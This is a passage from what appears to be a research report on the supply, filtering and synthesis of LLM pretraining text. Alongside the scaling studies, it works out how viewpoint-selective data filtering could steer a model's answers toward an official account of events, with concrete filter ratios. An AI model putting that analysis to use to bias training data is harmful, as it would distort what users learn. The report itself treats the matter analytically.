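Villalobos and colleagues combined two projections to forecast when developers would use the whole stock of text. One extended the past growth of training corpora. The other estimated how much text compute-optimal models would need as training compute grew. The combined forecast had an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032. If models stayed compute-optimal, the stock would be enough for a training run of 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations, which the group expected in 2028. That is about 400 times the compute of the trillion-parameter run in the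 Chinchilla projections.

Overtraining uses more text for the same compute, so the stock would run out sooner. If developers overtrained by a factor of five, it would run out by 2027, and with a factor of 100 it would have run out in 2025. The group noted that Llama 3 70B was already overtrained by a factor of ten. Developers could make the stock last longer by making models larger without adding text. This could bring the same gains as using up to 100 times more compute, but then progress from scaling would level off.

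### Supply and demand at the end of 2026

No disclosed corpus has come close to 300 trillion tokens, the central estimate of the effective stock. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion is 11 percent of that estimate and a third of its lower bound. The comparison is fair because a training run's token count, like the effective stock, includes repetitions. The scenario in which text ran out in 2025 has not come true for any developer that publishes its figures.

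It is harder to tell how fast demand is growing. DeepSeek more than doubled its corpus between V3, which used 14.8 trillion tokens in December 2024, and V4 in 2026. Extrapolating from only these two models, a developer that kept up this pace would reach 300 trillion tokens around 2030, within the forecast interval. But none of the 2026 reports above exceeds the 36 to 40 trillion tokens of the largest 2025 models. Parameter counts are still growing, though. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which Kimi (2026) presented as the first open model of its size, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2. Closed developers could be well ahead of all these figures.

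High-quality text runs short much earlier than text in general. The K2-Horizon developers combined Common Crawl with two other collections of web pages and specialized sources. After removing duplicates, they had 6.75 trillion tokens in 7.75 billion documents. They then scored the documents for quality, and the top two grades held only 1.9 trillion tokens. Kojic and colleagues write that "high-quality data is scarce, so we repeat it."

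These working collections are also much smaller than the 60 to 150 trillion unique tokens implied by the Epoch estimate. Some of the difference comes from filtering by language. Poolside's web pipeline, for example, selects English pages. The estimate describes what people have put on the public web, which a developer has to find, extract and judge before using.

Synthetic text has changed the calculation most. Villalobos and colleagues left it out because in 2024 it had reliably helped only in narrow areas such as mathematics and programming. Two years later, it makes up close to half of K2-Horizon's 22-trillion-token corpus, including general prose such as legal memoranda and lesson plans. Developers can therefore increase the token count without finding an equal amount of new human writing. K2-Horizon's corpus contains about 12 trillion tokens of human text, fewer than Meta reported for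 Llama 3.1 in 2024.

Based on these figures, a general shortage of text has not yet stopped anyone from building a strong open model. But a developer limited to approved text has less to use, because the 300 trillion tokens include all public web text good enough to train on, regardless of the opinions it expresses or which governments would object to it.

### Shared corpora

Some developers build on text that others have already collected. About 70 percent of Motif 3's corpus, or nearly 9 trillion tokens, comes from Nemotron, a family of datasets that the chipmaker Nvidia gives away. The datasets include web pages, code, mathematics, legal texts and examples of instructions with answers. Motif's developers used every public part of Nvidia's pretraining collection, filtered some parts further, and collected or generated most of the rest of the corpus themselves.

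K2-Horizon also draws on Nvidia's data. Its developers prepared about 7.5 trillion tokens of it for possible use, but they do not say how many the models saw. They also used public collections of code and web pages from Common Crawl, which is the starting point for Nvidia's web datasets too. Two models from different countries and organizations may therefore have learned from many of the same pages.

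They often learned from the same rewritten versions of those pages. About three quarters of the Nvidia web tokens kept for K2-Horizon are synthetic, meaning that a model generated them from the original pages as paraphrases, translations into English, or questions and answers. The K2-Horizon developers also had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B write 1.2 trillion tokens of solutions to math problems. A developer who relies on such text accepts the choices of whoever selected the pages and whatever the rewriting model added or left out.

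This gives the curator of a popular dataset a lot of influence. If Nvidia removed a subject from Nemotron, the change would affect every model later trained on it, and the developers of those models might not notice. That influence is limited because developers can add other sources, as both of these did, and Nvidia's datasets are public, so outsiders can search them for gaps.

Shared pools of text also contain mostly English. In A.X K2, a Korean model, English makes up 73 percent of the text in the first stage of training and 90 percent in the last. K2-Horizon's developers prepared 512 billion tokens of Arabic but only 78 billion of Chinese, partly because their main Chinese source keeps just the top tenth of pages by quality score. Cowen expected Chinese developers to "anglicize" what their models learn. This happened with A.X K2, at least in the language of its text, but the cause was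 the larger supply of English text already collected and cleaned rather than censorship.

### Reading 30 trillion tokens

At 250 words a minute, it would take 1.5 billion hours to read a corpus the size of Poolside's, 30 trillion tokens, before training on it, assuming the text is English. That is a year's work for 750,000 people working 2,000 hours each, if each page is read only once and no time is spent discussing doubtful cases.

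A thousand full-time readers would cover about 40 billion tokens a year, enough by the Chinchilla ratio for a model with only 2 billion parameters. Even skimming the 7.75 billion documents in the web collection behind K2-Horizon, at ten seconds each, would take nearly 11,000 full-time readers a year. Ten seconds may be enough to recognize spam or pornography, but it is hardly enough to find one unwelcome paragraph in a long article on economic history.

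So developers leave the decisions to classifiers, as they did for Olmo 3. For K2-Horizon, three classifiers scored every web document for quality, and each document kept its highest score. The developers also built a small program that displays random documents, and they say reading them was one of the most valuable things they did, because it exposed many faults in their software.

Checking a random sample of documents is a good way to find common faults but a poor way to rule out rare ones. If a reader checks 10,000 random documents from the K2-Horizon collection, which would take about eleven weeks at their average length, and finds nothing forbidden, the reader can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 contain forbidden material. The collection has 7.75 billion documents, so as many as 2.3 million could still contain it.

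Software can search the whole corpus for known wording. To keep test questions out of K2-Horizon's training text, the developers searched for runs of eight tokens that also appeared in the tests, scored how much of each question had been copied, and removed more than 88,000 documents. A censor could use the same method to find and remove copies of a banned speech or leaflet. It would miss paraphrases and translations, as the developers acknowledge for their test questions, and a corpus that is nearly half synthetic contains a lot of paraphrase.

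## Experiments on quality filtering as compute grows

Developers discard most of the web before training, and for years their models improved as they discarded more. Newer experiments suggest that the advantage of strict filtering shrinks as training compute grows and may eventually disappear. This may concern an authority that wants to discard most of the web for political reasons, but the results address only part of its problem, because the filters tested remove noise, not opinions.

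### Rules, classifiers and thresholds

Most quality filters, like Olmo 3's, apply simple rules and then a classifier that scores each page by its resemblance to a set of good examples. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the standard procedure, in which developers then keep only the pages that score above some threshold. A higher threshold gives a cleaner but smaller corpus.

The best-known strict filter comes from *DataComp-LM*, in which Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built a public testbed for comparing training sets. They started from 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl and applied the rules of an older dataset, RefinedWeb. After removing duplicates, they kept roughly the top tenth of the remaining pages by classifier score. The examples of good text used to train the classifier, like those for Olmo 3's, were mostly questions or instructions with answers. The resulting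 dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6 percent of the pool.

The classifier uses only words and pairs of neighboring words, yet it did better than more elaborate methods, such as asking a language model whether a page would be helpful. Human judgments of quality were of little use. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of the text the classifier selected scored 64 percent on MMLU. Llama 3 8B, trained with 6.6 times as much compute, scored 66 percent.

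A high score from this classifier does not mean that a page is good in general. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found that it gives the lowest possible score to many well-formed, informative texts, including news articles, because they are not written as questions and answers. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on French and English models, mixed 25 questions from two standard tests into web text, and the classifier ranked all of them in the top 5 percent. Keeping only that top 5 percent would therefore make any test questions leaked onto the web about 20 times as common in the filtered data.

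Some of the measured advantage may come from this preference for exam-like text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared two models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. One used text filtered only by the RefinedWeb rules, and the other used the part of that text that the classifier selected. The classifier raised the MMLU score from 54.6 to 63.1 percent, but raised the average of nine other tests by less than one point.

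### Why strict filters win on small budgets

In every test size that Li and colleagues set up, the pool holds about 57 times as many tokens as the model will train on. A model with a budget of 138 billion tokens, for example, draws on a pool of 7.85 trillion. A filter that keeps only 2 percent of that pool still leaves enough text for the whole training run, and each page of spam it removes makes room for a better page. Under these conditions, a strict filter is unlikely to hurt the model.

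In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when strictly filtered text runs out. They trained models for ten epochs on DCLM-Baseline, which is strictly filtered, and compared them with models trained for one epoch on ten times as much text from RefinedWeb, which is filtered more loosely. The repeated DCLM-Baseline text gave better results at several compute budgets, up to a 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on 252 billion tokens, or about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. This result depended on stronger weight decay, a setting that makes memorization harder. With the usual setting, the ten-epoch model scored 0.489 on an average of 22 tests, and doubling the weight decay raised this to 0.523. One epoch of fresh, strictly filtered text scored 0.550, so repetition lowered the score, but by less than looser filtering did. Fang and colleagues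 expect that when text is much scarcer than compute, a developer would do better to repeat the RefinedWeb text a couple of times than to repeat the strictly filtered text many times.

*Repetition over Diversity* (Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik, 2026) tested filtering in German, which has less text than English, by training models with 350 million parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The model trained on the strictest selection, 28 billion tokens seen 3.6 times, had an average test score of 39.2, compared with 34.4 for a model trained on a single pass over random German web text. A model trained on a different strict selection, which another group had made with other classifiers, did worse than the one trained on random text, scoring 33.1 after 4.8 passes.

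In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) found that, even on a tiny compute budget, one pass over unfiltered web text produced a better model than 32 passes over the strictly filtered DCLM-Baseline text. Roughly 32 passes are needed to make up for what the filter removes. They think an intermediate filter with fewer repetitions would probably beat both. They also found that repetition harms mixture-of-experts models sooner. With 80 million active parameters, these models began to get worse at 4 repetitions, while dense models did so at about 8. The damage depends on total parameters, and the largest current models have a great many, so a filter that forces a developer to repeat text should harm these models more.

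### The best threshold changes with compute

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* shows that larger budgets favor looser filters even if the model sees no text twice. The filter in this study, called BETR, ranks pages by their similarity to questions from standard tests. The researchers trained models on the top 3, 10, 30 and 100 percent of a web dataset and fitted a scaling law to each. They found that the best share to keep, F, in percent, grows with training compute C roughly as

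F = 4 × 10<sup>−5</sup> × C<sup>0.25</sup>

The share therefore doubles each time compute grows 16-fold. The best of the four options was 3 percent at 10<sup>20</sup> operations, 10 percent at around 10<sup>22</sup> and 30 percent at 10<sup>23</sup>. The researchers suggest that small models need clean text because they can learn only a limited amount, while larger models can also learn the less common information in noisier pages.

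Taken literally, the formula reaches 100 percent at about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which the largest developers have already passed. But the researchers fitted their scaling laws to models trained with at most 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, and they note that another kind of curve might fit better near 100 percent. Their dataset, Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, had already been cleaned and deduplicated and was partly synthetic, so keeping all of it is very different from keeping all of the web. The formula also assumes that model size grows with compute. When the researchers held model size fixed and only added text, the best filter loosened much more slowly. Developers who overtrain small models are closer to this case.

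Loosening a filter does not always improve results. *FLUX* (2026) tried a range of thresholds on a recent crawl and got the best test scores by keeping 27 percent of the tokens. Keeping 31 or 33 percent gave slightly worse scores. The differences between neighboring thresholds are poor evidence about large models, though, because the models tested were very weak. The one trained on the 31 percent selection scored 29 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent.

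### Training on everything

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked which corpus produces the best model when compute is unlimited. Nobody outside the largest companies could test this on all of Common Crawl, so Mohri and colleagues took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from the pool of Li and colleagues and made five filtered versions of it.

| Version | What the filter requires | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
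|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | At least two occurrences of words such as "the" and "with" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Few repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | A high score from a language classifier | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | All of the above and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb, then deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

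They trained models of several sizes on each filtered version and on the full sample, varying the number of passes from a few to very many and tuning the weight decay each time. They measured the average loss on three collections of clean English text, one educational and one synthetic. These tests should favor the filtered versions, since the full sample is mostly spam, fragments and text in other languages.

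For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, training on the full sample gave worse results than training on any of the first four filtered versions in the table, and more training seemed unlikely to change this. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the full sample started worse but overtook all five filtered versions after enough training. This happened earlier for larger models. The best result, a loss of 3.37, came from a model with a billion parameters trained on the full sample, and the loss was still falling as the models grew.

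To address the objection that 14 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text are too few for any sizable model, Mohri and colleagues gave that version 100 million tokens, more than its fair share. The full sample still did better. Results on three question-answering tests were noisier but showed roughly the same pattern.

They next deliberately added junk, either random strings of letters arranged like words or new web pages with the words of each page shuffled. Small models got worse with either kind. At 330 million parameters, models trained on the sample plus shuffled pages eventually did better than the model trained on the sample alone, in every case but one. In that case, shuffled text made up almost 90 percent of the corpus, and the model was still improving when the experiment ended. Mohri and colleagues explain that a model can still learn from a shuffled page which words occur together.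 Shuffling a page that contains "The capital of France is Paris" leaves "France" and "Paris" on the same page. Random strings contain no such information, and the larger models mostly learned to ignore them.

A simple mathematical model gives the same result. Suppose that a linear model has to learn several unrelated tasks, some useful and some junk, and that it can always tell from the input which task it faces. If it has room for r independent patterns and the data contain ρ of them, its lowest possible error, apart from random noise, is

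σ<sup>2</sup><sub>r+1</sub> + … + σ<sup>2</sup><sub>ρ</sub>

where the σ's measure the strength of the patterns, from strongest to weakest. A model with enough room learns every pattern, so the sum is zero and the junk does no harm. A smaller model has to leave some patterns out, and if the junk is strong, the ones it leaves out may be useful. Real language models are far more complicated, but this at least shows why size could decide whether junk matters.

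### From a small sample to the whole web

It is much less certain that the result holds for a full crawl. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters, but the only filter they tested was the RefinedWeb rules. Larger samples needed far more training before the unfiltered text outperformed the filtered text. For a model with a billion parameters, this took about one epoch with 670 million tokens, three with 2 billion and ten with 10 billion, so a sample 15 times larger needed about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer epochs, while for a model with 80 million parameters, the unfiltered text never outperformed the filtered text with the largest sample.

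To predict how much compute it would take for unfiltered text to be better for the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, they fitted two scaling laws. One assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, as in recent practice, and the other assumes four epochs. Both give an answer near 10<sup>30</sup> operations, but they describe very different models, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token, the first implies a dense model with about 17 trillion parameters, trained for about 42 epochs, and the second implies one with about 170 trillion parameters.

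Mohri and colleagues put the largest pretraining runs at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, citing a 2025 document on xAI's Grok 4. The crossing point is 2,000 times higher, at about 10<sup>30</sup>. Closed developers may have since used more compute without disclosing it, but in a forecast that Mohri and colleagues cite, training runs reach only 10<sup>29</sup> by 2030. Among open models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the same estimate, a hundred-thousandth of the crossing point. Raw Common Crawl is therefore unlikely to become the best corpus for any developer soon.

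Several differences between the experiments and real training could also move the crossing point. The experiments used only dense models, which suffer less from repetition than mixture-of-experts models do. Their text was a small random sample collected before 2023, so it contained fewer duplicates than the whole archive and little AI writing. Adding synthetic text would probably delay the crossing, since it gives the developer more clean tokens to use first. Mohri and colleagues also tested only five filters, and a better one could stay ahead for longer.

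The experiments give stronger evidence that the best filter loosens as compute grows than that the crossing point is 10<sup>30</sup> operations. Strictly filtered text won some of the comparisons above, but no model in those comparisons took more than about 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, a ten-millionth of the crossing point. Fang and colleagues expect developers to turn to looser filters as compute grows. The BETR study found the same trend without repeating any training text.

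### Looser filters in production

Poolside ran into this problem when it trained its first large model, Laguna M.1. It filtered pages with what the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* calls a high-precision pipeline, which kept almost no bad pages but rejected many good ones. Over more than 30 trillion tokens, the text it favored was repeated too often. Poolside also found that no set of rules worked well, because broad rules removed useful pages of middling quality and narrow ones caught only a small part of the noise.

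For its next model, Laguna XS.2, Poolside switched to a high-recall pipeline, designed to keep every useful page even if some poor ones get through. Annotators first rated sample pages from 0 to 5 on separate scales for noise and information, because a page can be full of menus and advertising and still contain a good explanation. They also gave each page an overall grade for its value in training. Poolside labeled pages most densely at the low end of these grades, to separate useless pages from imperfect ones.

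Software then rates all the pages on properties such as educational value, information density and commercial bias, and combines the ratings into one score. The pipeline rejects only pages it can confidently identify as noise, which make up 25.8 percent of the web samples. It also recovers about 34 percent of the high-quality pages that the old rules and word-based classifiers had thrown out. Poolside sorts the remaining pages into groups by score and takes fewer from the lower groups, so a page that passes the filter may still be left out of the training text.

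Much of the selection now happens in the sampling, so the 25.8 percent is not comparable with the 98 percent that DCLM-Baseline discards. Poolside loosened its filter because a strict selection of the web can't supply 30 trillion tokens without heavy repetition. The change did not follow from a larger compute budget, since Laguna XS.2 is much smaller than M.1 and took about an eighth of the compute for a similar amount of text.

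Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives another reason to distrust standard filtering rules. For a model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, Reflection AI sorted web pages into mathematics, code, science and general text, then used separate filters for each group. When it checked the technical pages it had kept against the standard rules, it found that those rules would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in each technical group, about 1.8 trillion in all, probably because formulas and code do not look like ordinary prose.

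Small experiments make strict filters look better than they will in the final run, because a small experiment never runs out of strictly filtered text. To correct for this, Reflection AI also changed its tests, shrinking every source in proportion to the length of the experiment so that a small model repeats each source about as often as the final model will. Experiments without this correction, including many of those that made strict filters popular, poorly predict the results of runs of 20 or 30 trillion tokens.

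### What this means for political filtering

With the compute used to train current models, a developer can discard a large majority of web pages and end up with a better model, so these results don't show that discarding most of the web is harmful in itself. But an authority's selection would differ from a quality filter's, because it would be drawn only from text the authority had approved, while the few percent a filter keeps are chosen from everything.

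Suppose a political filter approves one page in ten, regardless of quality. DCLM-Baseline would shrink from 3.8 trillion tokens to 380 billion, and the less strictly filtered RefinedWeb version of the same pool from 24 trillion to 2.4 trillion. To get 7 trillion tokens of web text, about as much as K2-Horizon used, a developer would need 18 passes over the remaining DCLM-Baseline text but only 3 over the RefinedWeb text. Studies of repetition suggest that 3 passes do little harm and 18 do a good deal. The sensible choice would be to relax the quality standard within the approved pages, and the experiments with junk suggest that a large model would tolerate this well. In this respect, the no-filter result means that political filtering would reduce the model's performance less, though the loss would grow with compute as the discarded pages became more useful.

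The test scores in these studies don't show what a model knows about the subjects an authority would remove. Mohri and colleagues measured average loss on general English text, and a model could do well on that while knowing nothing about a particular massacre or election. Removing a subject also seems to work differently from removing noise. A noise filter helps less with more compute, whereas *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that a model trained without a chosen subject falls further behind on it as compute grows.

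A large model can also easily ignore noise, because it can tell noise from ordinary text. When Mohri and colleagues looked only at the first token of each document, where nothing yet shows whether the words are in order, the models trained on shuffled pages lost their advantage. They make an explicit exception for false statements in good prose, which a model can't tell from ordinary text in this way. They expect that a model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" will learn the wrong capital.

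They argue that this is rare in Common Crawl. For questions in four subjects, including astronomy and world religions, they searched for pages with matching keywords and had a language model judge them. Pages that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one. But these are textbook questions with settled answers. Pages about a disputed election or a border conflict could well contradict each other often, and an authority may favor the account that most of the web rejects.

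Mohri and colleagues also give a formula for when a filter improves an answer. It treats a trained model as a vote among training examples, in which examples similar to the question count for more. If p is the share of the vote for the desired answer, and the filter keeps a fraction a of the examples that support it and a fraction b of those that contradict it, the loss on that question falls by

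−ln(p + (1 − p) b/a)

The filter helps only if b is smaller than a. When p is 0.95, even a perfect filter lowers the loss by just 0.05, so filtering for accuracy would do little for the textbook questions. The formula also applies when the desired answer is an official account of events. Suppose 20 percent of the pages about those events support that account. A filter that keeps all of these pages and one in twenty of the others would raise the account's share to 83 percent. Reaching 95 percent would require a filter that keeps only about one in 76 of the contrary pages.

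By this formula, choosing text for its viewpoint can change a model's answers a great deal even where removing noise changes almost nothing, but only if the filter recognizes the viewpoint with few mistakes. A quality classifier cannot recognize viewpoints that accurately because it responds mainly to style and format. Poolside's grading scale comes closer because its "clearly harmful" grade covers misinformation as well as faulty logic and toxic text. Whoever labels the sample pages must therefore decide what counts as misinformation, and a government could substitute its own definition without changing the rest of the pipeline.

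A filter's mistakes may also matter more when it is meant to remove every page about a forbidden event than when it selects for quality. If a model can learn from pages with their words in random order, it may also learn something from the few forbidden pages that the filter misses, or from passing mentions on permitted pages. Average loss doesn't measure whether the model would learn enough to answer a question about the event.

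## Models trained only on restricted or synthetic text

Developers have trained models entirely on text chosen by rules that have little to do with quality. Some rules admit only text with an open license, some only text from before a certain year, and some only text that other models generated from a small set of articles. Nobody designed these rules for censorship, but the resulting models are the closest existing tests of what a model loses when it is trained on a closed collection.

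### Openly licensed text

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected mostly English text that anyone may use, change and share for any purpose. They included public domain and openly licensed works, but excluded works whose licenses forbid commercial use or adaptation. They gathered 7.6 terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, code, court decisions, old books and Wikipedia. Filtering and removing duplicates left 1.8 terabytes, or about 460 billion tokens.

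Very little of the open web meets this rule. Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl archives for pages with a Creative Commons notice, checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand, and kept about 15 billion tokens. Patents make up more than a third of the filtered collection. For a training mixture of a trillion tokens, the researchers used only a quarter of the patents and repeated most of the better sources six times. They trained Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model, on this mixture.

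The table compares Comma with Llama 1 and MPT, two models from 2023 that are the same size and were trained on the same number of tokens, but of unlicensed text. It also includes Qwen3 8B to show how a model trained on 36 times as many tokens performs.

| Test | Comma | Llama 1 | MPT | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 tests | 54.7 | 53.4 | 54.3 | 71.3 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 42.4 | 34.8 | 30.2 | 77.0 |
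| HumanEval (programming) | 36.5 | 19.9 | 27.3 | 94.5 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 62.6 | 76.2 | 77.6 | 77.0 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 70.8 | 77.2 | 77.3 | 78.2 |

The averages are close, but Comma is better at academic subjects and code, and much worse at everyday situations. Kandpal and colleagues think it is worse at everyday situations because the Common Pile has few personal blogs, tutorials, or pages about hobbies and sports.

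Comma does less well against newer web data. In the researchers' own small test, which trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens each, Comma's mixture averaged 40.8, while FineWeb, a well-filtered web dataset, averaged 43.7. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) also compared datasets at equal compute and ranked Comma's mixture and another licensed collection below every curated dataset without a license rule. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a more competitive corpus of 211 billion tokens, which fills the gaps in licensed text with synthetic instructions and reasoning. Its average score came close to that of FineWeb-Edu, an educational web dataset, almost entirely because of two tests that reward instruction-like text. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu led by 64 percent to 59.

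The bigger problem is the limited amount of text that the license rule allows. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model on 2 trillion tokens by repeating the mixture twice, with up to 16 passes over some sources. It scored 57.4, between Llama 2 at 55.8 and DeepSeek's first model at 58.8. But by the repetition formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, 460 billion tokens can replace at most about 7.4 trillion fresh ones, however often they are repeated, and the lower estimate of Wu and colleagues puts that limit at 2.5 trillion. A license rule that barely lowered scores at the amounts of training text used in 2023 would therefore probably lower them considerably at 30 trillion tokens.

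Selecting text by licence is also quite different from selecting it by opinion. The openly licensed news sites in the Common Pile include both Meduza, an independent Russian outlet, and Tasnim, an Iranian agency close to the Revolutionary Guards.

The Swiss model Apertus was trained under a milder rule. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, and removed those sites' pages from earlier crawls too. They still had enough text to train models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, and they report results close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) measured the effect of honoring opt-outs more directly, by comparing models trained with and without the excluded pages, and found no significant difference. Those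 models were small, and the gap could widen if more publishers opt out. Because the Apertus rule left 15 trillion tokens, its results are also weak evidence of what a strict rule would do.

### Text from before a cutoff date

A historical cutoff removes whole subjects as well as most of the text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, using the same design and compute. Talkie scores lower than its twin on average, but removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 closes about half the gap. The two models perform similarly on core tests of language understanding and numeracy.

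Transcription errors may explain much of the remaining gap, because software transcribed all the text from scanned pages. In controlled experiments, training on ordinary machine transcriptions was only 30 percent as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. An authority choosing among modern digital texts would not have this problem, so restriction may weaken a model of talkie's size less than talkie's results suggest.

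In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on about 2.6 passes through 54 billion tokens. Nearly 98 percent of the text comes from books in Harvard's library. On ARC-Easy, a test of school science, the model scored 43 percent. GPT-2 XL, a web-trained model from 2019 with about a fifth as many parameters, scored 51 percent, and Qwen3-4B scored 77 percent.

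Some of the gap on other tests comes from their wording. Luo and colleagues took HellaSwag questions about timeless activities such as cooking and fishing, and had a modern model rewrite some of them in the prose of around 1800.

| Model | Training text | Modern wording | Old wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | Up to 1913 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| Talkie | Up to 1930 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | Web, up to 2019 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
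| Qwen3-4B | Web, up to 2025 | 66.2 | 54.0 |

With the old wording, talkie scores close to Qwen3-4B. Standard tests are written in the language of the web, so they probably also underestimate models trained on other unusual text collections, including an approved corpus.

Rewording cannot supply a subject that the training text lacks, however. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text several example programs in Python and 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved a few, but every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, a model turned a program for encoding messages into one for decoding them by changing a plus sign to a minus. Models trained on the web, which contains code, did far better.

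The supply of old text is limited too, although Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a corpus of pre-1918 Polish that contains only 3.1 billion words.

### What leaked past the cutoff

Both groups tried to remove all later information, and neither fully succeeded. Levine and colleagues filtered documents with a classifier for anachronistic phrases, but an early version of talkie with 7 billion parameters still produced facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version produces some details of World War II, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such information can come from modern documents with the wrong date, or from old books with modern introductions and footnotes.

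Luo and colleagues measured the leakage with a list of historical events from 1700 to 2025. They first calculated how well each model predicts a short description of each event, in bits per byte (the usual loss converted to bits and divided by the text's length in bytes). The historical models predict events after their cutoffs less well than earlier events, while Llama 3.1 8B shows no such change.

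They then asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events and give the year. The chat version of talkie got both right for 34.5 percent of events before its cutoff and for none of the 1,025 after it. When the year did not have to be right, the figures were 53.3 and 0.9 percent. TypewriterLM's best version got both right for only 6.2 percent of events before its cutoff. Its low leakage rate of 0.1 percent is therefore weaker evidence that later text was kept out of its training data, because a model that answers few questions correctly about earlier events will also show little sign of any later text that leaked in.

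The researchers traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way the library catalog dates some journals and series. It lists them under the year they began, so later volumes of a series that started before 1913 passed the date filter.

These results are fairly encouraging for someone who wants to keep facts out of a model, but filtering by date is unusually easy. A book printed in 1900 cannot mention the New Deal unless someone added to it later. A censor has to screen recent texts on permitted subjects, any of which could mention a forbidden event in passing.

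### Turning a small corpus into a large one

Developers can get around the shortage by using synthetic text. The simplest method is rephrasing, in which a developer gives a trained model, called the generator, a page and an instruction, such as to rewrite the page as a tutorial. Because the generator picks words partly at random, the same page and instruction can produce many different versions. The developer then trains a new model on a mixture of the rewritten pages and the originals. Training on several wordings of the same information seems to teach the new model more than repeating one wording.

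Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, generated more than a trillion tokens to find out which choices matter in making synthetic training data. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each, half rewritten and half original web text, and averaged their scores on 12 tests. The instruction used for rewriting mattered most. Models scored 15.3 when web pages were rewritten as math problems with worked solutions, 14.8 when they were rewritten as tables with a question, and 14.5 when they were rewritten as lists of frequently asked questions. Models trained on the web dataset DCLM without any rewriting scored 13.8, higher than those trained with Wikipedia-style paraphrases (13.1) or summaries (13.0), so rewriting text does not always make it better for training.

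The size of the generator mattered little. With the math instruction, student models scored 13.8 when the generator was Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, 15.3 with 1 billion and 14.8 with 27 billion. Larger student models also gained little from generators above 1 billion parameters. But a more complicated instruction, to plan before rewriting, worked better with a 4-billion-parameter generator.

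Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, measured how much rephrased text can make up for a shortage of original text. As in their earlier work on scarce text, they started with 200 million tokens of web pages and assumed unlimited compute. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each page up to 32 times, then trained models with 300 million parameters on the originals and the rewrites. The loss on held-out web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, as much as it would have with 1.48 times as much original text. More rewrites seemed unlikely to help much.

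Turning the same pages into long documents, called megadocs, increased the gain further. One method joins all the rewrites of a page and puts the original at the end, which raised the gain from 1.48 to 1.64 times. The other cuts the original into pieces and has the generator write reasoning at each cut that leads from the text before it to the text after it, which raised the gain to 1.80 times. Megadocs seem to help mainly because a model can train on them for about five times as many steps before it overfits.

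These gains are small compared with the amount of text generated. At the average length of a rewrite, 32 versions of every page total about 3.7 billion tokens, almost 19 times the original corpus, but they helped only about as much as 50% more real text would have. A token count that includes synthetic text can therefore greatly overstate how much a model can learn about the world from a corpus.

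### Models grown from a seed

*It's All Training* (2026), from the French company Pleias, takes the idea furthest. Its corpus, SYNTH, starts from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, most of them from a list of articles that Wikipedia's editors consider vital. The seed passages contain about 80 million tokens, and the finished corpus contains nearly 80 billion.

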